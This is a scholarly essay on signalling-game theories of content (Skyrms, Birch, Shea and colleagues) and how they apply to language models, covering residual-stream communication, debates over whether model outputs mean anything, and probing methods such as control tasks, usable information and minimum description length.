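Skyrms derives a signal's propositional content, which can be true or false, from the states the signal rules out. A monkey might face one of four equally likely situations: an eagle is near, a leopard is near, a snake is near, or there is no predator. If a call's content is ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩, the call raises the probability of an eagle to 0.6 and of a leopard to 0.4, and reduces the other two to zero. Skyrms says its propositional content is "an eagle or a leopard is near".

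Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that this kind of content can never be false. The call would be false if a monkey gave it when there was no eagle or leopard, for instance when there was only a snake. But if monkeys ever do that, the probability of a snake given the call is above zero, so the call does not rule out snakes and its content includes them. Dretske's requirement of certainty also made false content impossible.

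Skyrms does recognise misinformation, which occurs when a signal raises the probability of a state other than the actual one. But any vague signal does this, even when it is true. If an eagle is overhead, a call that means "eagle or leopard" is true, but it also raises the probability of a leopard.

### Functional content

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) keeps informational content and adds a second kind, functional content. A signal's functional content consists of the states that help explain why senders and receivers keep using it as they do. This is a version of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on function. A vervet monkey's snake call can mean "snake" even if most of the calls are false alarms, as long as the practice persists because of the times when a snake is present.

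Functional content exists only at an equilibrium that selection maintains, and only if the receiver responds to the signal differently from at least one other signal. Shea and colleagues first work out a baseline for each party, which is its average payoff if the receiver ignored signals and always performed the single best act. A state enters the content of a signal only if both parties do better than their baselines when the sender uses the signal in that state. For a receiver who always responds to signal $m$ with act $a$, the weight of state $s_i$ is

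$$w_i = P(s_i \mid m)\,\min\big(u_S(s_i,a) - \bar u_S,\; u_R(s_i,a) - \bar u_R\big),$$

or zero if either difference is not positive. Here $u_S$ and $u_R$ are the payoffs to sender and receiver, and the bars mark their baselines. If the receiver varies her response, the calculation uses her average payoffs. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a vector that adds up to 1.

Shea and colleagues test this on a game in which males advertise their quality to females. A male gets a payoff of 2 if he mates and 1 if he does not. A female gets 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one and 1 for refusing. Sending a showy signal reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 0.25 and a low-quality male's by 0.5. At one equilibrium, all high-quality males signal, and enough low-quality males signal to make up half of all signallers. Females accept half of the males that signal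 and none that do not.

The signal does not rule out either kind of male, so on Skyrms's account it has no propositional content. Its functional content depends on how payoffs compare with a baseline without signals. Most males are of low quality, so without signals a female does best to refuse them all, and both sexes get 1. When a high-quality male signals, the female gets 1.5 on average and the male gets 1.25 after subtracting what he loses by signalling. When a low-quality male signals, she gets only 0.5, which is below her baseline. Only the high-quality state passes the test, so the signal means "high quality", and it is false when a low-quality male sends it.

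The definition gives an odder result when there are fewer signals than states. Another of Shea and colleagues' examples has three equally likely states but only two signals, and sender and receiver always get the same payoff. The sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2, and the receiver's response gives a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Without signals, the best fixed act would give an average payoff of 4. The payoff in state 2 does not exceed this baseline, so the signal's functional content is state 1 alone. By the same reasoning as in the mating example, the signal should be false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, even though the pair are doing as well as two signals allow. Shea and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they describe the mating signal as the first of their cases in which a signal is sometimes false. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1 instead of 4,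 the content would be "state 1 or state 2" and the signal would always be true, but so small a change in payoff should not turn a false signal into a true one.

Shea and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. When signals carry a large payoff penalty, both parties can be stuck at an equilibrium where they do worse than they would without signals, and then no signal has functional content, however well it tracks the world. In another of their games, the sender of a signal benefits only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2, so the signal has a different functional content for each.

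### Content at the nearest separating equilibrium

Birch keeps Skyrms's measure but proposes that a signal's propositional content is what it would indicate at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual state. At a separating equilibrium, senders use a different signal for each state of the world, so every signal is perfectly informative. If the game has no such equilibrium, the nearest one is the one that could be created with the smallest change in costs or payoffs.

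The mating game has no separating equilibrium at its present costs, because an accepted signal would gain the same low-quality male 1 and costs him only 0.5. If the cost rose to 1, he would no longer gain by cheating, and an equilibrium in which only high-quality males signal would become possible. The reverse code, in which low-quality males signal and females accept those who don't, would require a reward of at least 1 for signalling instead of a cost. The honest code requires a much smaller change to the game, so on Birch's proposal the signal means "high quality" and the low-quality male's signal is false. Functional content gives the same result in this case.

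Birch's own example is the Philip Sidney game, in which an animal that may be needy or healthy can signal to a relative, who decides whether to give it something. At some equilibria, all the needy animals and some of the healthy ones signal. Birch argues that the nearest separating equilibrium is usually the one where only needy animals signal, which makes the healthy animals' signals false. In a reverse code, healthy animals signal and the relative gives only when there is no signal, but Birch considers the conditions for this biologically implausible. *Maynard Smith revisited* gives some reason for caution, because simulated agents that learned to play this game arrived at "donate only if no signal". If the reverse code were the nearest separating equilibrium, the needy animals' signals would be false instead.

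Skyrms and Barrett raise a more direct objection. Suppose a sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and for state 3 sometimes uses signal 2 but more often signal 3. The receiver usually responds to signal 1 with the act that suits state 1. The smallest change that would give each state its own signal is to reassign the rarer signal 2 to state 2. Birch's proposal therefore implies that signal 2 means state 2, although the sender never uses it in that state. In terms of functional content, signal 2 means state 3, which is the more natural reading.

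Skyrms and Barrett prefer to determine a signal's content from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. *Photinus* males and females both gain when the flash comes from a *Photinus* female that is ready to mate, so that is what the flash means, and a *Photuris* female's flash is false. Functional content again gives the same answer. Skyrms and Barrett accept that their proposal does not cover a signal that is never used in a common interest.

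None of these proposals determines what counts as a single state. Vervets sometimes give their leopard call for a cheetah. If leopards and cheetahs are separate states, Birch's proposal can treat the call as false, but if "large cat" is one state, the call is true. Birch calls this the partition problem and offers no solution. One could treat circumstances as the same state when each act has the same payoff in all of them, but in nature almost any difference in circumstances changes payoffs a little, so there would be far more states than any real population could distinguish. Payoffs narrow the disjunction problem, but someone still has to choose the states.

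The proposals also depend on a working practice, either the actual one or one that is clearly nearest to it. If the wife reverses her code and her husband keeps to the old one, they always fail. Their payoffs fall below the baseline, so the rings have no functional content. Either partner could restore the match by switching, so the two working codes are equally near and Birch's proposal doesn't settle what the rings mean. To call her rings false now, one has to add a fact about the couple's history, that the husband's code was the established one.

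### Signals that describe and signals that direct

When the couple's code works, one ring coincides with both rain and an umbrella, so it could mean "it is raining" or "bring an umbrella". Godfrey-Smith doubts that Skyrms's information about acts captures the second reading, because there is no point in telling receivers how the probabilities of their own acts have changed. He thinks simple signals have imperative content instead. The philosopher Ruth Millikan held that they describe and direct at the same time, and called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations. Other philosophers have proposed conditions under which a signal would only describe or only direct.

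The two kinds of information suggest a rough test for translating a signal. Suppose monkeys give the same call for leopards and snakes, and listeners always climb a tree. You can predict from the call what listeners will do but not which predator is near, so "climb!" is a better translation than "leopard". Now suppose they give another call only for eagles, and listeners on the ground run into the bushes while those in the treetops climb down. This call identifies the predator, but the response depends on where the listener is, so "eagle" is the better translation. The test is not decisive, because someone could still translate the first call as "leopard or snake", which is the partition problem again.

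Whether a representation describes or instructs affects how it can go wrong, because an instruction can be bad to follow but not false. Van Koevering and Field found that requests written in a style associated with women received plainer replies. If a state inside the model links the style to the replies, it might describe the writer as a woman or instruct the model to write plainly. If the writer were a man, only the description would be false. Zubek and colleagues complain that models of communication concentrate on descriptions and neglect instructions.

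### Signals made of parts

So far each signal has been a single unit, but sentences have parts that contribute to the meaning of the whole. Freeborn studies a game in which two senders tell a receiver what a professor is wearing. The outfit is equally likely to be a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender reports the garment and the other the colour. Once the players have learned to succeed, each pair of words carries 2 bits of information about the outfit.

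To check whether the receiver understands both words, as it appears to, Freeborn uses a test from the philosopher Travis LaCroix in which the second sender replaces "red" with an unfamiliar word, "rouge". A receiver who understands the parts should still learn from "rouge dress" that the garment is a dress, and so get 1 bit from the message instead of 2. Half of all messages contain the new word, so the average loss should be half a bit. In Freeborn's simulation, the standard receiver lost almost a whole bit. It had a separate urn for each pair of words and none for single words, so every message containing "rouge" was entirely new to it. LaCroix (2022), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, concludes that syntax alone cannot make signals compositional in these games.

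Freeborn attributes the problem to the receiver and builds two others. The "minimalist" receiver has an urn for each word. If it just pooled the balls from the two relevant urns, it would respond correctly to "red dress" only half the time, because "red" also supports the red suit and "dress" also supports the blue dress. Freeborn therefore adds a function that increases the best-supported act's advantage over the others. With this addition, the receiver learned the code and lost only about half a bit when "rouge" replaced "red". Freeborn notes that this receiver is in effect a very simple neural network, with words as inputs and acts as outputs.

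The "generalist" receiver keeps records for single words and for pairs. How much information it loses depends on what it assumes about a new word. If it treats every combination with "rouge" as unknown, it loses almost a bit, like the standard receiver. If it assumes that "rouge" has no bearing on what it has already learned about "dress", it loses about half a bit. Freeborn counts this choice as an advantage, because different situations may call for different assumptions. But the reinforcement was the same in both versions, so the generalist's understanding of the parts comes from the assumption and not from the reinforcement.

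## Theory: whether a language model contains senders and receivers

One of Freeborn's successful receivers is in effect a small neural network, so a real language model might contain senders and receivers too. Earlier components might signal to later ones through the residual stream, or the whole model might signal to the person who reads its replies.

| Role | Between components | Between model and reader |
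|---|---|---|
| Sender | An earlier component | The language model |
| State | Some feature of the text so far | Whatever the reader wants to know |
| Signal | The numbers the sender adds to the residual stream | The reply |
| Receiver | A later component | The reader |
| Act | What the receiver adds to the stream, and so the prediction | What the reader believes or does |
| Sender's payoff | Lower training loss | Higher ratings in training |
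| Receiver's payoff | Lower training loss | True beliefs, successful actions |

The training loss measures the model's error. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of $p$, the loss for that token is $-\ln p$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all tokens.

### Earlier and later components

Training uses a single loss for the whole network, so no component can gain at another's expense. This satisfies Lewis's assumption that sender and receiver have a common interest.

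Copying text is an example of a task in which one part of a model sends a signal to another. Suppose a text mentions Mary Smith and later says "Mary" again. Attention heads are the units that bring in information from earlier positions. At the position of "Smith", a head in an early layer adds a vector that depends on the preceding token, "Mary". At the second "Mary", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that vector to attend to the position of "Smith" and copies "Smith" into the prediction. The early head is the sender, the preceding token is the state, and the induction head is the receiver, whose act is selecting a position. If "Smith" does come next, copying it lowers the loss.

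Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured which components could communicate like this. Each component writes to certain directions of the residual stream and reads from certain directions. If a matrix $W$ describes what the writer adds and a matrix $R$ describes what the reader picks up, their coupling is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert},$$

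where the bars denote the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). $C$ is 0 if the reader picks up nothing that the writer adds, and 1 if both use a single direction and it is the same one. For randomly oriented components, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the length of an activation. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768.

Wang mapped seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Between 70 and 89% of the pairs of heads in each model were more than two standard deviations from chance. Some pairs were strongly coupled, while others had directions that overlapped less than chance would predict. Before training, only 2 to 3% of pairs were that far from chance on either side. In two models whose training Wang could follow, strong coupling appeared within the first thousand steps and the below-chance overlap came later. Training therefore matches writers with readers, much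 as an engineer matches an encoder with a decoder. It does so more directly than learning from urns, because gradient descent computes how each change in the sender would affect the loss through the receiver, whereas Skyrms's players learn only whether they succeeded.

The copying circuit also appeared in the map, although Wang computed the map from GPT-2's weights without running the model on any text. A head already known to mark the preceding token wrote most strongly to the part of each induction head that selects positions. All five induction heads belonged to one community of 30 closely coupled heads. To test that community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same tokens again, a repetition that a model can predict only by copying. Fixing the output of the 30 heads at its average removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on the repetition, compared with a median of 1.9%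 for random sets of heads matched by layer. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. A sender or receiver may therefore be a group of heads, even if most of its members do little on their own.

Signalling requires more than a channel. The couple in the umbrella game had a phone line before they had a code, and would still have had one if neither had ever called. Wang says the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic". Neurons with closely aligned directions did tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But two neurons can also be active together because both respond to the same word.

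Fixing the heads' output is stronger evidence, because it shows that copying depends on what the community writes. It does not show what any one head sends to another, since all 30 changed at once. Wang also deleted two directions from the residual stream, chosen because many components use them and they carry more information about position than about words. In GPT-2 small, this removed 92.3% of the copying advantage, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 5. In the largest model, the loss rose by 8.6, which divides that probability by more than 5,000, so the deletion damaged far more than the model's ability to copy.

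The rest of the signalling account plausibly applies to the head that marks preceding tokens. Its output varies with the preceding token, induction heads can use that output to find the token to copy, and copying reduces the loss whenever text repeats. Wang tested only copying, so it is unknown whether the other communities' channels carry signals.

Lewis's signaling game fits a language model imperfectly, because the receiver in his game cannot see the state. Wang found that heads and neurons in every layer of GPT-2 are coupled to the token embeddings more strongly than chance. A later component can therefore get some information directly from the text and may not depend on an earlier component for it.

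### The model and its reader

In pretraining, a model predicts text that already exists, and no reader responds to its predictions. Developers then usually fine-tune the model. People or other AI systems rate its replies, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). In biologists' terms, the output of a model without fine-tuning is a cue for its readers, like the click rate of a rattlesnake's rattle, because its effect on them did not shape it. A fine-tuned model's replies are closer to signals, because their effect on raters helped to shape them.

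The model's payoff can differ from the reader's. The reader benefits from a reply if acting on it works out, but training rewards the model if a rater likes the reply. Raters who can check an answer will tend to reward what helps readers, but those who can't may reward a confident mistake. If the weights stay fixed after release, a reader who acts on bad advice doesn't change the model, and the reader's experience affects later models only if developers use it to train or choose them. Any equilibrium would be between the public and a succession of models, because a single conversation is too short to establish one.

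The model also doesn't always observe the state, as a sender usually does. It can read a contract that a user pastes in, but if the user asks whether a bridge is safe, it has only what other people wrote about the bridge, so it relays their signals.

### How training could give a state a function

On the signalling account, payoffs matter to content because they explain why a practice persists. Teleosemantics usually explains persistence by natural selection. Toads with an internal state that responded to small, dark, moving things caught more flies, so responding to such things became the state's function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training works similarly, because it keeps the weights that reduce the loss. They consider it irrelevant that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in a useful direction. Either process provides a goal, and therefore a distinction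 between working normally and malfunctioning.

This argument does not imply that everything a probe can find has a function. For instance, Llama's activations contain information about the gender of a sign-off name, but that information may be a by-product that never reduced the loss, and if so, it has no function.

Theories that derive content from history face an objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson, which Landau and Keren apply to AI. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, Swampman, would behave just like the original, but neither selection nor learning would have produced his states. If content depends on history, his thoughts are not about anything. The equivalent language model would be one whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained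 model.

Nicholas Shea, one of the philosophers who proposed functional content, accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but argues that Swampman would acquire it by interacting with his surroundings, learning from feedback and developing patterns of success and failure. On this view, functions can come from learning or design as well as from evolution, so ordinary language models could have them. The random duplicate is a harder case because it cannot learn from feedback if its weights never change. People might keep using it because it works, but that would give a function to the whole model more clearly than to any state inside it.

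Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that such theories presuppose what they should explain. Dretske's account of learning, for instance, assumes a system that is already organised to respond to its own indicators. Skyrms's urns represent nothing beforehand, which answers part of the objection, but someone still has to decide which acts count as successes. In a language model, the developers do this by choosing the loss. Wu also holds that a system has full-blown representations only if its own organisation registers their errors as failures; an outside observer's verdict is not enough. Training meets this requirement if the program that computes the loss counts as part of the system. After training, that program no longer runs, so the model would have to register its errors some other way.

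### Functions about text or about the world

The training loss depends only on text, so a model's states might have functions that concern only text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. Some understanding of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training could favour states that track physical facts. One function often serves another, as when a heart keeps an animal alive by pumping blood.

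The comparison with the toad is weaker for pretraining. A toad that snaps at a pellet gets no food, even if the pellet produces the same state in the toad as a fly would, so its success depends on what is actually there. In pretraining, predicting a false sentence in the training text lowers a model's loss as much as predicting a true one. Once the text is fixed, the facts make no further difference to the loss.

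*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes the same point with a thought experiment about a community that speaks English\*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its members produced the same text as English speakers do, a model trained on that text would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. Hattangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistical stand-ins for meaning. Someone who thinks content depends on history can reply that the two models are identical but their states differ in content, because different things explain the text they were trained on. But then nobody could determine the content by examining the weights alone.

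What a state in the model has the function of tracking depends on how far back the explanation of its usefulness in training may go. People write that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and a state that links Paris and France in this way reduces the loss because people write this. The state can have the function of tracking a fact about France if the explanation may start from the city, but it tracks what people write if the explanation must start from the text. The two readings give different results for popular errors. If most texts say that people use only a tenth of their brains, a state that leads the model to predict this is false on the first reading but works as it should on the second.

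Fine-tuning strengthens the case for functions that concern the world, because the reward depends on the facts when a rater checks an answer before scoring it. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points to another source of functions. Developers train a model to predict tokens, but they also select models for what they can do. If they keep a model because it answers medical questions correctly, that success helps explain why it is still in use.

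### Whether the outputs mean anything

A model's internal states could have content even if its outputs meant nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to a person who reads French aloud without knowing the language. The person has beliefs, but whether the French sentences mean anything when that person says them is a separate question.

They argue that language models have internal content because the models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for it. On their account, the models' internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent and result from a kind of selection, so they do not have to choose a theory of content. But much of the evidence for different conditions comes from different models, such as one trained only on moves in the board game Othello, so it does not show that any single state meets all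 the conditions.

Søgaard sorts the debate over meaning in language models into five positions. They differ over inferential meaning, which consists of relations between expressions (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), and referential meaning, which connects expressions to things.

The most sceptical position denies that models have either kind of meaning. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people at either end. They argued that if one of these people invented a catapult, the octopus would not understand what it was, because it would know only patterns in the messages. Goldstein and Levinstein take no firm view on the octopus, but suggest that a capable enough listener could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists do about things too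 small to see. Søgaard adds that most models are too small to memorise their training data, so they have to infer what comes next. He suspects that most sceptics accept inferential meaning and deny only reference.

On another view, patterns of inference can give words their meaning. Models handle implication, synonymy and analogy well, which supports this view, as does the fact that many meaningful words refer to nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that patterns of inference cannot supply meaning by themselves. A model may follow the rules for "and", deriving "A and B" from A together with B, and either one from "A and B". An electrical circuit can have the same structure, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false". The rules define the word "and" only if A and B already stand for something true or false.

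Other philosophers hold that structure can also establish reference. Separately trained models of two languages arrange their words so similarly that researchers can match the vocabularies without a dictionary. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax or inferential relations. He calls this weak reference, because matching English words to German ones connects text to other representations of the world and not to the world itself. He also cites findings that models perform better when their structure is closer to that of other languages or of knowledge bases, but this correlation between models does not establish that the structure causes the better performance.

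Hattangadi and Schoubye's main argument is that a language model's outputs are meaningless because the model lacks the intentions that help to determine what words mean. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and understands her to mean that, but most people would judge that what she said is false. Her intention therefore helps to determine what "bat" means, even against the more natural interpretation. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has no such intentions because it learns only which tokens follow which. In their view, readers give its outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them.

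Hattangadi and Schoubye's argument rests partly on the mistaken claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning it has. The embedding is the same, but the activations in later layers also depend on the context, so a model can distinguish the two uses. Hattangadi and Schoubye could still answer that distinguishing the uses doesn't amount to having an intention. But their requirement of intentions applies only to language. Nobody thinks that a firefly's flash needs an intention behind it, so a model's output might have content as a signal without being a meaningful sentence of English.

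Externalists think causes outside the speaker can determine what a word refers to, so even words don't need intentions behind them. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a system called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. Nothing in its calculations explains why the number is about credit, since the same network, trained on other data, might have learned to predict people's favourite films. But programmers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. On Cappelen and Dever's theory, a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training.

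Hattangadi and Schoubye object that a name like "Muhammad" has millions of bearers. If the name's dominant source is a famous boxer, then a system that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. An externalist could avoid this by looking for the source of the activation in its context instead of the source of the name alone. Søgaard's objection is harder to answer. If being connected to human text were enough to understand language, a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would count as understanding it.

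The last of the five positions is that only chatbots can refer, because they have learned from human feedback. Søgaard attributes it to Patrick Butlin and to Mollo and Millière. A model trained only on text has no evident connection between its vectors and the things that words refer to, a difficulty that Mollo and Millière call the vector grounding problem. In signalling terms, feedback adds a receiver whose responses affect the sender. Søgaard replies that fine-tuning might leave a model unchanged if it was already good enough at conversation. The original and the chatbot would then be identical, yet only the chatbot and its copies would understand language. He finds this absurd, but the case is like Swampman's, and anyone who accepts that history determines content already accepts that identical systems can differ in this way.

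Søgaard favours a sixth position, on which internal structure and external causes both contribute to meaning. Structure may fix the meaning of colour words, for example, while names depend on chains of use. One of his reasons is that training starts from random weights, so two models can learn different associations from the same text. Both may complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked doors with slamming and the other because it has linked them with Benny. The external causes are the same for both models, so they alone cannot explain why the first seems to understand the sentence better.

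## Decoding studies: what can be read from a model's activations

Two models may complete "Benny slams the" with "door" for different reasons, so the output alone doesn't show what each has learned. Decoding studies look for the difference in the activations. They usually use a probe, whose scores are easy to misread because a probe can learn things the model has not.

### How researchers train and score a probe

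Researchers collect inputs and label each one for the property they are studying. They run the inputs through the model without changing its weights and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then train a classifier to predict the labels from some of these activations and test it on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for parts of speech. They used a corpus in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. Their model was ELMo, a language model from 2018 that is not a transformer but also computes an activation for each word at each layer. If $h$ is the activation for a word, a linear probe gives each possible tag $y$ the probability

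$$p(y \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b)_y.$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ computes a score for one tag as a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The vector $b$ adds a constant to each score, and the softmax function converts the 45 scores into probabilities. Training on 39,832 sentences adjusts $A$ and $b$ to make the correct tags more probable. On sentences outside the training set, the probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly. A more powerful probe, with a layer of 1,000 artificial neurons between the activation and the tag, reached 97.3%.

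### Control tasks

These scores might mean that ELMo computes each word's part of speech, or that the probe identifies the word from its activation and has memorised a tag for it. Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Nikolaou and colleagues found that ordinary language models do seem to preserve the whole prompt.

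To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Random tags follow no rule of English, so the probe has to learn them word by word. The linear probe got 71.2% of them right and the more powerful one 92.8%. The difference between a probe's score on the real task and its score on the control task, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the other.

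The more powerful probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, since the probe did almost as well on meaningless tags. It was also larger than necessary. With 10 neurons in its extra layer instead of 1,000, it still scored 97.2% on the real tags, while its score on the meaningless ones fell to 80.6%. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. There the large probe did slightly better on random answers (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

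A probe with too much capacity can also introduce its own errors. One such probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined them, although there is no evidence that ELMo itself combines them.

However, the control score depends on the model's activations as well as the probe, because a probe can recover a word's random tag only if the activation identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the model. It gets 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, but another test in the same paper contradicted this ranking. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the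 model's activations contribute nothing to the control score.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, still recommends control tasks, and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is too strong, because a property can be easy to decode from the wording of the input even if the model has done nothing with it. Garg's classifier, which had no access to the model, predicted users' attributes from the text about as well as the probes did from activations, and a control with random labels would not have revealed this.

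### Usable information

Since a score depends on both the activation and the decoder, one option is to build the decoder into the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted decoders, such as all linear ones. A decoder $f$ takes an activation $x$ and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to each label $y$. The uncertainty that remains is the average number of bits of surprise for the best decoder in the set:

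$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

Usable information is the amount by which seeing the activation reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the decoder sees no activation. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, the result is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise the measure has a direction, because $Y$ may be easy to predict from $X$ when $X$ is hard to predict from $Y$.

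Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with intercepted enemy messages in a code that unlimited computation could break. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but contain almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Decrypting them creates usable information, although it cannot add to the mutual information.

The same thing can happen between two layers. Suppose that the phrases "happy", "unhappy", "not happy" and "not unhappy" are equally common, and that an activation contains two numbers. The first, $a$, is 1 if the phrase contains "not", and the second, $b$, is 1 if it contains "un-". Together they determine whether the phrase is favourable, so they carry 1 bit about it. But a linear decoder can only add up a separate contribution from each number, and neither number helps by itself. Half the phrases with "not" are favourable and so are half of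 those without it, and the same is true of "un-". The best linear decoder therefore gives a probability of 0.5 every time, and the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer adds a third number, $c$, which is 1 only if both negations are present, then $a + b - 2c$ is 0 for favourable phrases and 1 for unfavourable ones. A linear decoder can now extract the whole bit, although the mutual information is still 1 bit.

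Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing cannot add information. *Data Checklist* (2024) corrects this, because the inequality applies to mutual information, not usable information. Processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any, which could explain why Van Koevering and Field's probe scores rise between the embeddings and the fifth layer.

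The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ introduces something like a receiver. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", and the amount changes with the reader, just as an encrypted letter is more informative to someone who holds the key. This is a substantial concession for an account that was meant to work without interpreters. But once the researcher has chosen $\mathcal{V}$, the amount of usable information is as objective as any other measurement.

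The decoder is still very unlike the receiver in a signalling game. Its only objective is to predict the label, and the researcher finds the best decoder in the set by training on the correct answers. If someone inverted the model's code, a retrained linear decoder would reverse its weights and predict just as well, whereas later layers that kept their old weights would make errors. Researchers often use linear decoders as a stand-in for those later layers. For the brain, Baker and colleagues note that a linear decoder may be too strict a stand-in, because single neurons can do more than add up their inputs, or too generous, because each neuron connects to only a few others.

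Limiting the decoder also allows for a kind of error. Usable information is never negative on average, but it can be negative for a single case. If a decoder sees the activation for a letter signed "Mary" and raises the probability of a female writer from 0.5 to 0.9, the activation provides −2.32 bits of usable information when the writer is a man. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a system relies on a limited decoder, the cases that decoder gets wrong can count as misrepresentations. For example, a linear decoder that separates faces from electrical outlets might classify a few outlets as faces. But such errors are the system's own only if it actually decodes that way, which a probe cannot establish.

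### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep powerful probes but charge for their complexity. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's activations, while only Alice has the labels. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, she could send each label in about $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ bits, so labels that the probe predicts confidently would need almost none. But Bob does not have the probe, so she must send that as well:

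$$L = L(\text{probe}) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to describe a probe and then to encode the labels using the probe and the activations. The mutual information between activations and labels limits how much the activations can shorten the encoding of the labels. The description of the probe is short if a simple rule connects the activations to the labels. Voita and Titov estimate the length of this description with a method that gives fewer bits to weights that need little precision.

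Alice can also avoid sending the probe. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without one, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j).$$

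Here $t_i$ is the number of labels Bob has after block $i$, $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on them, and $S$ is the number of blocks. The first block is only 0.1% of the data, so this code is short if the probe learns quickly.

Voita and Titov applied both methods to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using a probe with two extra layers. With the first method, the results for ELMo were:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (thousand bits) | Code length, random tags (thousand bits) |
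|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a longer code because the probe had to memorise them. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed for training reversed the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

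The two refinements rank the layers differently for parts of speech. Selectivity is higher for layer 2 (7.9 points against 5.6), but code length is shorter for layer 1. Layer 2 has higher selectivity because words are harder to identify from its activations, which lowers the control score. Code length for the real tags does not depend on the control task, so it is shorter for the layer from which the probe can extract the tags more easily. Both rankings are valid because they measure different aspects of what a decoder would have to do.

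In a second experiment, on a larger set of tagged text, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. A probe tagged 95.7% of words correctly from the first random layer and 97.8% from the corresponding trained layer. The random layer required a longer code, 273,000 bits rather than 209,000. On the signalling account, the random layer's states have no function from training, because training never shaped them. They still carry the information, so decodability alone cannot show that a state has a function.

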